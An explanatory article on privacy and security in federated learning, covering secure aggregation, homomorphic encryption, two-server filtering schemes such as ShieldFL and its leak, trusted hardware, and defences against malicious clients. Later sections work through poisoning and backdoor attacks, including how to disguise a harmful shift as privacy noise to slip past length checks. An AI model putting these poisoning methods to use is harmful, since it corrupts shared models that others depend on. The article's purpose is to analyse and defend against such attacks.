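*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports ε directly. The system it describes finds words that people often type but that are missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. Each phone adds noise to its contribution, and anonymous aggregation strengthens the privacy guarantee for the final list.

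| Use in Gboard | Year reported | Published value | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish next-word model | 2023 | ρ = 0.81 | About 9.4 |
| More than twenty language models | 2023 | ρ from 0.2 to 2 | About 4.5 to 15.6 |
| Finding new words in US English | 2024 | ε = 0.315 | 0.315 |

The guarantee for new words is strong, since an ε of 0.315 limits the change in any likelihood to a factor of 1.37, apart from δ. For the Spanish model the limit is more than 12,000, so the formal guarantee is weak, though the noise may still defeat practical attacks.

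These values also depend on Gboard's very large number of users. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* describes how hard it is, even there, to maintain a model's quality with strong privacy when few people take part. Ten factories would probably have to settle for protecting individual recordings, or find another way to hide their updates from the server.

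## Can encryption protect updates without hiding attacks?

Ten factories are too few to hide their updates by adding noise. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of their updates, with no added noise. But it also hides the individual updates that filters such as Krum and FLTrust need to compare.

### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three devices hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The mask is 4 for devices 1 and 2, 10 for devices 1 and 3, and 3 for devices 2 and 3. In each pair, one device adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

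| Device | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 4 + 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 | − 4 + 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | − 10 − 3 | −4 |

The server adds 19, 6 and −4 and gets 21, the same as the sum of 5, 7 and 9. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out.

Real protocols use numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If they run from 0 to 99, device 3 sends 96 instead of −4, and the total of 121 wraps to 21. When masks are drawn evenly from the whole range, wrapping makes every message equally likely whatever the device's value, whereas in ordinary arithmetic a very large message would suggest a large value. The range must be larger than the largest possible sum, and the devices must first round their updates to integers.

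To get a weighted average, each factory multiplies its update by its number of recordings and sends that number as one more masked value. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of recordings.

### How two devices agree on a mask

Phones in a federation usually can't contact each other directly, so the server relays their messages, but it must not learn their masks. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* with Diffie-Hellman key agreement, a standard way to create a shared secret over a public channel.

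A prime number *p* and a base *g* are public. Each device picks a private number *a* and publishes the remainder of gᵃ after division by *p*. Take *p* = 23 and *g* = 5. A device with the private number 3 publishes 10, because 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 10. A device with the private number 4 publishes 4, because 5⁴ = 625 leaves a remainder of 4. The first device raises 4 to the power of 3, and the second raises 10 to the power of 4. After dividing by 23, both get a remainder of 18, which is their shared secret. The server sees only 10 and 4, and with numbers of realistic size it can't feasibly work out the private numbers from them.

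The vibration model has 300,000 parameters, so each pair of factories needs 300,000 masks. Both factories generate the same masks by feeding their shared secret into a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. They therefore exchange only short public keys.

A dishonest server could replace the devices' public keys with its own and pose to one device as all the others. It would then know every mask on that device's update and could read the update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having each device sign its keys with a registered identity. In the factories, the supplier runs the server, so someone else should register those identities.

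### What happens when a device drops out

Suppose device 3 loses its connection after the other two have sent their messages. The server adds the messages and gets 19 + 6 = 25, but the two devices' actual values add to 12. The extra 13 comes from the masks of 10 and 3 that they shared with device 3.

To prepare for this, each device splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other device. Any *t* shares are enough to restore the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. If *t* is 2, the key can be the starting height of a straight line and the shares points on it. With a key of 6, the line 6 + 2x gives the shares 8, 10 and 12. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point fits lines with any starting height. When device 3 disappears, the remaining devices send the server their shares of its key. The server recreates the masks and subtracts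 13 to get 12.

This creates a new problem if device 3 was just slow. Its message of −4 may arrive after the server has recreated the masks, and the server can then calculate −4 + 13 = 9. Each device therefore adds a second mask and shares that out too. If device 3's second mask is 20, it sends 16, and removing the first masks leaves the server with 29 instead of 9. The other devices reveal either a device's key or its second mask, but never both.

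A dishonest server might tell some devices that device 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't, to collect both secrets. The stricter version of the protocol prevents this by making the devices sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures. If up to three of ten factories might collude with the server, *t* has to be 7. The protocol then survives three dropouts, and any sum the server learns includes updates from at least four honest factories.

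*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) counts five rounds of communication in this protocol, from advertising keys to removing the masks. An edge server can handle this easily, but a battery-powered sensor would have to stay awake or wake repeatedly until the last round.

### How the cost grows with the number of devices

Bonawitz and colleagues give a formula for the traffic per device. The table shows the results for the vibration model with 16-bit values, which take 600 kilobytes without masks.

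| Devices | Traffic per device in each round | Compared with no masks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 MB | 1.25 times |
| 100 | 0.88 MB | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MB | 2.0 times |
| 10,000 | 3.4 MB | 5.6 times |

Each device exchanges keys and secret shares with every other device, so this part of its traffic grows with the number of devices. Each masked value also needs a few more bits as devices are added, because the sum can be larger.

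Computing time could be a bigger obstacle for a small device, because the device has to generate a full set of masks for every other participant. If generating masks takes 50 processor cycles per byte, a 120-megahertz microcontroller would take about 3 seconds with ten participants but nearly 7 minutes with 1,000.

Dropouts mainly burden the server. Bonawitz and colleagues measured the computing time on a workstation, with 100,000 values per device.

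| Devices | Each device | Server, no dropouts | Server, 10% drop out | Server, 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 s | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

For each missing device, the server has to regenerate the masks that device shared with every survivor. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this as a major bottleneck and proposes recovering the sum of the survivors' masks in one step. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces each device's work by having it share masks with a limited number of neighbours. That work then grows roughly with a power of the logarithm of the number of participants. However, a server that controls all of a device's neighbours can remove that device's masks.

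### Adding numbers without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data. In Paillier's system, which many federated designs use, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them:

Enc(a) · Enc(b) mod N² = Enc(a + b)

A number *m* encrypts to (1 + mN) · rᴺ mod N², where *N* is the product of two secret primes, *r* is random, and "mod" means the remainder after division. In a toy example with *N* = 35, N² is 1,225. With *r* = 2, 3 and 4, the values 5, 7 and 9 encrypt to 718, 1,097 and 709. The product of these ciphertexts mod 1,225 is 264, which decrypts to 21, the sum of the three values. If a factory drops out, the server multiplies the ciphertexts it has.

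The protection depends on who holds the private key. If the supplier's server has it, the server can decrypt each update before adding it to the rest. The factories could share one private key and keep it from the server, but then any factory that obtained another's ciphertext could read it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier designs. If the key is split, several parties must cooperate to decrypt anything. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that creating a split Paillier key requires either a trusted third party or a resource-intensive protocol.

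Homomorphic encryption doesn't detect tampering, because anyone with the public key can change the encrypted number. An intruder who multiplies a ciphertext by Enc(−6) turns an update of 0.1 into −5.9 without decrypting it. So the factories also have to authenticate their messages.

### Packing many values into one ciphertext

According to Wu and colleagues, a Paillier ciphertext takes up at least 6,144 bits at a common security level. That is 384 times the size of a 16-bit value. Encrypting each parameter separately would increase the vibration model's update from 600 kilobytes to 230 megabytes.

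Packing makes the encrypted update smaller by putting many values into one large number. If one factory packs 5 and 2 as 5002, and another packs 7 and 4 as 7004, the sum is 12006, which contains the separate sums 12 and 6. With 20 bits for each value, enough to add values from ten factories, one ciphertext holds 153 values and the whole update takes up 1.5 megabytes.

Packing makes the values harder to use separately. A sum that outgrows its space spills into the next value, so a malicious factory could corrupt neighbouring parameters by sending numbers that are too large. Multiplying two packed numbers also mixes their contents, which makes similarity tests difficult.

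CKKS, a newer kind of homomorphic encryption, packs lists of decimals and allows multiplication as well as addition. It introduces small errors, which machine learning usually tolerates. Wu and colleagues give an example with 2,048 values per ciphertext and a 56-bit modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around). They compare those 56 bits with Paillier's 6,144, but a CKKS ciphertext contains 4,096 numbers of 56 bits each. The vibration update would take about 4.2 megabytes, more than with packed Paillier. CKKS is still attractive because it is fast and supports multiplication, though multiplying ciphertexts usually requires larger settings than those in the example.

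### What encryption costs small devices

*FedHENet* (2026) shows that homomorphic encryption can add little computing time when there is little to encrypt. In a test with ten clients, encryption made the data they sent 2.25 times as large but added less than 5% to computing time. The overhead was 840 milliseconds per client. *FedHENet* reaches its best accuracy in a single round, so each client encrypts only once. The overhead would add up over the 20 or more rounds that other methods need.

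Hybrid encryption moves most of the work to the server. The device encrypts its data with a fast ordinary cipher that barely increases their size, and sends the cipher's key encrypted homomorphically. The server then decrypts the cipher inside the homomorphic encryption, which leaves the data homomorphically encrypted without revealing them.

*Federated Learning* (2025), a paper on this hybrid approach, compared it with BFV, a homomorphic system for integers. Encryption took 0.33 seconds with the hybrid and 3.18 with BFV alone, which also required uploads more than 2,000 times as large. The hybrid only halved total traffic, presumably because the server still returned its results as BFV ciphertexts. Accuracy after ten rounds was 97.6% with the hybrid, 98.0% with BFV and 98.9% without encryption. The server's aggregation became much slower, which is a reasonable tradeoff if the server has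 much more computing power than the devices.

Special circuits can further speed up the device's part of the work. *HHEML* (2025) ran the ordinary cipher on reprogrammable circuits on a small development board, which cut the client's processing time from 356 milliseconds in software to 6.5 milliseconds. It was only about twice as fast as an earlier hardware design for the same cipher. The board encrypted inputs for a remote model rather than full model updates, which usually contain far more numbers.

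These timings don't measure how much energy a battery-powered sensor would need. Sending data by radio often uses more energy than computing, so more than doubling the size of an update could matter more than a 5% increase in computing time.

### Encrypting or sending less

Selective encryption, used by the 2024 system MaskCrypt, protects only the parameters that reveal the most about the training data. If a factory encrypted a tenth of the vibration update with the CKKS settings above and sent the rest as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the update would shrink from 4.2 to about 1.5 megabytes.

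It is hard to know which parameters are safe to expose. For example, the recording with vibration strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 produced weight gradients of 0.1 and 0.04 and a bias gradient of 0.2. If the factory encrypts only the bias gradient, the server can no longer calculate the two strengths, but it can divide 0.1 by 0.04 and learn that the first strength is 2.5 times the second. That ratio might be enough to recognise a worn bearing.

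Devices can also reduce the data they send by sending only part of the update, such as the 1% of parameters that changed most. This discards information and may slow training. It also conflicts with pairwise masks, because each mask cancels only if both devices send the parameter it covers. If one factory sends parameters 3 and 8 and another sends 3 and 9, the masks on 8 and 9 remain in the sum.

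*Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) adapts masking to these shortened updates, but fewer devices then contribute to each parameter. If only one factory sends parameter 8, the "sum" for that parameter is the factory's own value.

### What a sum still gives away

Secure aggregation hides who contributed information more reliably than it hides the information itself. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model whose updates can reveal the words people typed. With secure aggregation, the server may still learn that somebody in the group used a particular word, but not who.

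Hiding the individual updates can't stop the text-recovery attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which needs only the average of the updates. Encrypting that average on its way to the clients wouldn't help either, because the attacker is a client and has to decrypt it to continue training.

The sum also protects less when the group is small or changes little between rounds. In the example with three devices, device 1 can subtract its 5 from 21 and learn that the other two updates add up to 16. If device 2 shares its 7 with device 1, device 1 can work out that device 3 sent 9. Suppose instead that device 3 leaves after one round and the sum falls from 21 to 12. The server could then guess the 9 if the other two updates had barely changed. Adding noise would make these inferences less exact.

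### Why hidden updates help an attacker

Suppose nine factories each send an update of 0.1 and a tenth sends −5.9. If the updates are masked, the server can compute only their sum, −5.0, and cannot detect the outlier because the sum would be the same if every factory had sent −0.5. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that the server may have no data with which to test the result.

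The server can discard an obviously wrong sum and try again with other devices. But Bonawitz and colleagues concede that smaller manipulations are hard to detect, such as a client doubling its real values. A malicious client can also sabotage the protocol by sending malformed messages until too few devices remain. The researchers leave identifying the culprit to future work.

*SAFELearning* hides updates within small random groups and compares the groups. If the ten factories form five pairs, the attacker's pair averages −2.9 and the other four each average 0.1. The server can reject the odd pair, but it also loses the honest factory's update. In a pair, either factory could find the other's update by subtracting its own from the pair's sum. Larger groups would hide each factory better but dilute the attack, making it harder to detect.

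Research has often treated privacy and security separately. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that most earlier surveys of federated learning covered only one of them. The table compares four ways of checking updates while keeping them secret.

| Approach | Who can see a single update | What the factories have to trust | Work for the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the update is within bounds | Nobody | The proof system | Calculating a proof for each update |
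| Similarity test on encrypted updates | Nobody, if the protocol is sound | Usually two servers and whoever creates the keys | Homomorphic encryption |
| Two servers with secret shares | Nobody | That the servers don't collude | Sending a share to each server |
| Aggregation in protected hardware | The isolated program | The chip and the program | Ordinary encryption and an attestation check |

### Proving that an update is within bounds

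A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A factory could use one to prove that every value in its hidden update lies within an agreed range.

Suppose the allowed values are the integers from 0 to 7 and the factory's value is 5. The factory writes 5 in binary as 101 and sends a commitment to each bit, which hides the bit and prevents the factory from changing it later. The factory then proves that each bit *b* satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1, and that 4 times the first bit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third equals the value it masked. Three bits can't represent 8 or more, so an oversized value has no valid proof.

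In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues judged that even one such proof would use more resources than their entire protocol. Less demanding methods have appeared since. Wu and colleagues cite one of them, EIFFeL, a 2022 system that checks the integrity of hidden updates. Producing a proof for 300,000 values may still be difficult for a small device. The factory could prove only that the update's overall length is within a certain limit, but that still involves every value.

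With a proof of this kind, an attacker can still send the largest harmful update the bound allows, so a proof that limits the length of updates would presumably stop backdoors no better than norm clipping does. The proof also can't show that the factory trained on honest labels.

### Dividing each update between two servers

With two servers, each factory can split its update into two random-looking shares and send one to each server. For example, an update of 5 might become 12 and −7, 7 might become 3 and 4, and 9 might become −6 and 15. The first server adds 12, 3 and −6 to get 9, and the second adds −7, 4 and 15 to get 12. Only adding the two results together gives the total of 21.

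The servers can also run a filter on the shares without reconstructing any update. Each server can do additions on its own, but multiplications require the servers to exchange more masked values, so the filter's design affects how much data they exchange. *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) cites earlier work that found FLTrust the best suited to such calculations. FLTrust compares each update with a single reference, while Krum compares every pair of updates.

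The two servers can read everything if they collude, so the supplier could run one and ask an industry association to run the other. Renting both from the same cloud company would weaken the protection, because one intruder or one court order might then reach both.

### How ShieldFL compares encrypted updates

ShieldFL, published in 2022, combines two servers with Paillier encryption. A trusted key centre splits the private key between them, and every factory scales its gradient to a length of 1 before encrypting it. The servers then do the following:

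1. They check that each encrypted gradient really has a length of 1, so nobody can gain influence by sending large numbers.
2. They calculate how similar each gradient is to the combined gradient from the previous round.
3. They treat the least similar gradient as the "poisonous baseline".
4. They give each factory a higher weight the less its gradient resembles that baseline, and add up the weighted gradients.

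For gradients of length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching values. Paillier can't multiply two encrypted numbers, so the first server adds random noise to both gradients and has the second server help decrypt and multiply them. The first server then removes the effect of the noise.

The rule assumes that the least similar factory is an attacker, but it may be an honest one with unusual pumps. Mia and Amini's tests suggest this rule can do badly. They trained a traffic-light model on pictures divided unevenly among 20 clients. In the tests with an attack, five of the clients were malicious. The table gives the final accuracy for four of the 14 rules they tested. The Krum and FLTrust attacks manipulate updates, while the scaling attack plants a backdoor and enlarges the update.

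| Rule | No attack | Krum attack | FLTrust attack | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.74% | 99.80% | 99.76% | 51.30% |
| FLTrust | 98.60% | 98.53% | 98.56% | 98.18% |
| FLAME | 99.41% | 99.26% | 99.18% | 99.44% |
| ShieldFL | 81.44% | 2.92% | 43.78% | 66.22% |

ShieldFL lost 18 points even without an attack. Another rule, CONTRA, also scored exactly 2.92% under the Krum attack, so both models were probably giving the same answer for every picture. Most attacks hardly affected plain averaging, which suggests the task was easy or the attacks were weak. The results are therefore better evidence against ShieldFL than in favour of the other rules.

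### The leak that Wu and colleagues found

In June 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that ShieldFL doesn't keep the gradients secret. The first server hides a factory's gradient and the previous combined gradient with the same noise. Suppose that for one parameter the factory's gradient is 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.3 and the noise is 7.2. The second server sees 7.3 and 7.5. It subtracts one from the other, and the noise disappears:

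7.3 − 7.5 = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2

The second server can do this for every parameter and every factory. It also learns the differences between any two factories' gradients. Every factory knows the previous combined gradient, which it needs for training. If one factory passes that value, 0.3, to the second server, the server can calculate that the other factory's gradient was 0.1. Wu and colleagues also say that the second server can recover the gradients completely by combining leaks from two stages of the protocol.

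They add that researchers had found leaks in two similar systems, PEFL and LSFL. In such designs, the servers compare every gradient with the same baseline, which makes it easy to work out how the gradients relate to one another.

Wu and colleagues argue that ShieldFL couldn't simply use different noise for the two gradients, because the similarity would come out wrong. That seems mistaken. Suppose the two values are 0.6 and 0.8, with noise of 3 and 5. The second server calculates 3.6 × 5.8 = 20.88. The first server knows both noise values, and Paillier allows it to multiply an encrypted number by a known one. It can therefore subtract 5 × 0.6, 3 × 0.8 and 3 × 5 in encrypted form:

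20.88 − 3 − 2.4 − 15 = 0.48

This is the correct product of 0.6 and 0.8. Independent noise would require more computation, but it would close this particular leak without a new kind of encryption.

### The repair and its limits

The repaired system uses CKKS, so the first server can multiply the encrypted gradients itself and add noise to the products. Suppose one gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the other is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.48 both times. The first server adds noise of 5 and 2, so the second server, which helps to decrypt the results, sees only 5.48 and 2.48. It returns their sum, 7.96. The first server subtracts the total noise, 7, and gets the similarity, 0.96.

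This takes two rounds of messages between the servers instead of four. The new system also records how each client behaved in earlier rounds and removes clients whose weights are suspiciously high. Wu and colleagues report that it resisted attackers who adapted their updates to those of honest clients.

The system's key distribution has a serious weakness. The key centre splits the same private key between the two servers, and again between the first server and each factory so that the factories can decrypt the new average. If the key were 20, the servers might hold 12 and 8, while the first server and one factory held 5 and 15. The first server and that factory could add their shares to recover the key and decrypt everyone's updates. Wu and colleagues claim that updates stay private as long as the two servers don't collude, but by this description, collusion between the first server and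 any one factory would also expose them.

The first server might be able to learn a factory's gradient without a partner if it deviated from the protocol. It chooses which encrypted vectors to compare, so it could encrypt the vector (1, 0, 0, …) and request its similarity to the gradient. The result would be the gradient's first value. Wu and colleagues claim privacy against a malicious server too, but the security proof covers only servers that follow the protocol.

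The paper also acknowledges that everyone has to trust the key centre, that a malicious server can falsify the result, and that the system doesn't fully address backdoors that change over time. It suggests dividing the key centre's job among several parties and requiring the servers to prove that they calculated correctly, though both changes would add overhead.

### Filtering inside protected hardware

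Protected hardware avoids most of this mathematics. The server runs the filter in a trusted execution environment and uses attestation to show the factories which program it is running. Each factory encrypts its update so that only this program can decrypt it. The program then applies Krum, FLTrust or any other rule to the decrypted updates and releases only the combined result.

This approach suits small devices because they need only ordinary authenticated encryption. At about 52 cycles per byte, encrypting a 1.2-megabyte update would take roughly half a second on a 120-megahertz processor. The server needs enough protected memory to hold the updates it compares. Ten updates take 12 megabytes, but 10,000 would take 12 gigabytes unless the program processed them in parts.

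The factories have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the filtering program. Side channels and forged attestations remain risks, and the program can't prevent attacks that use only the result it publishes. Secure aggregation with masks doesn't require the factories to trust the server's hardware.

### Poison hidden in privacy noise

Differential privacy can also help an attacker hide. When each device adds noise to its own update, random-looking updates are normal. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, Badsha and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who disguise harmful changes as this noise.

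Suppose honest factories add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of 300,000 parameters. An attacker shifts every parameter by 0.1 in a harmful direction and lowers the standard deviation of its own noise to 0.995. Since 0.1² + 0.995² is almost exactly 1, the update has the same typical length as an honest one, and a check on length would probably miss it. Over many rounds, the noise mostly cancels out, but the shifts add up if the attacker keeps using the same direction.

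The noise also undermines clipping. Suppose a factory has to clip its update to a length of 0.2 and then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each parameter. The hidden shift of 0.02 per parameter is small next to that noise, but over all 300,000 parameters it has a length of about 11, which is 55 times the limit. Once the noise has been added, the server can't enforce the limit without also shrinking the honest updates, because their noise alone has a length of about 110.

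In the attack designed by Hossain and colleagues, a malicious device uses the model's error in earlier rounds to adjust how much harmful noise it adds. They tested the attack against three detectors: one checked the length of updates, one their accuracy and one both. It outperformed a simpler attack, which made random changes, by 6.8%, 12.6% and 13.8% respectively. Because that baseline is weak, the percentages are a better measure of the benefit of adapting than of the damage a federation should expect.

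As a countermeasure, Hossain and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose how much noise each device adds. Less noise makes attacks harder to hide but gives honest devices less privacy. In the standard formula, halving the privacy parameter ε doubles the noise, which also doubles the size of the shift an attacker can conceal. They report that their method steadily approached an optimal policy in tests, but this doesn't guarantee that it would withstand an attacker who knew how it worked.

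Secure aggregation can reduce the noise each device has to add. If the server sees only the sum of *n* updates, each device can add noise with a standard deviation of *zC*/√*n*, and the noise in the sum will still have a standard deviation of *zC*. Each of 10,000 phones would add a hundredth of the noise it would otherwise need, so a proof that limits the length of the hidden update can be much stricter, but each of ten factories would still have to add almost a third.
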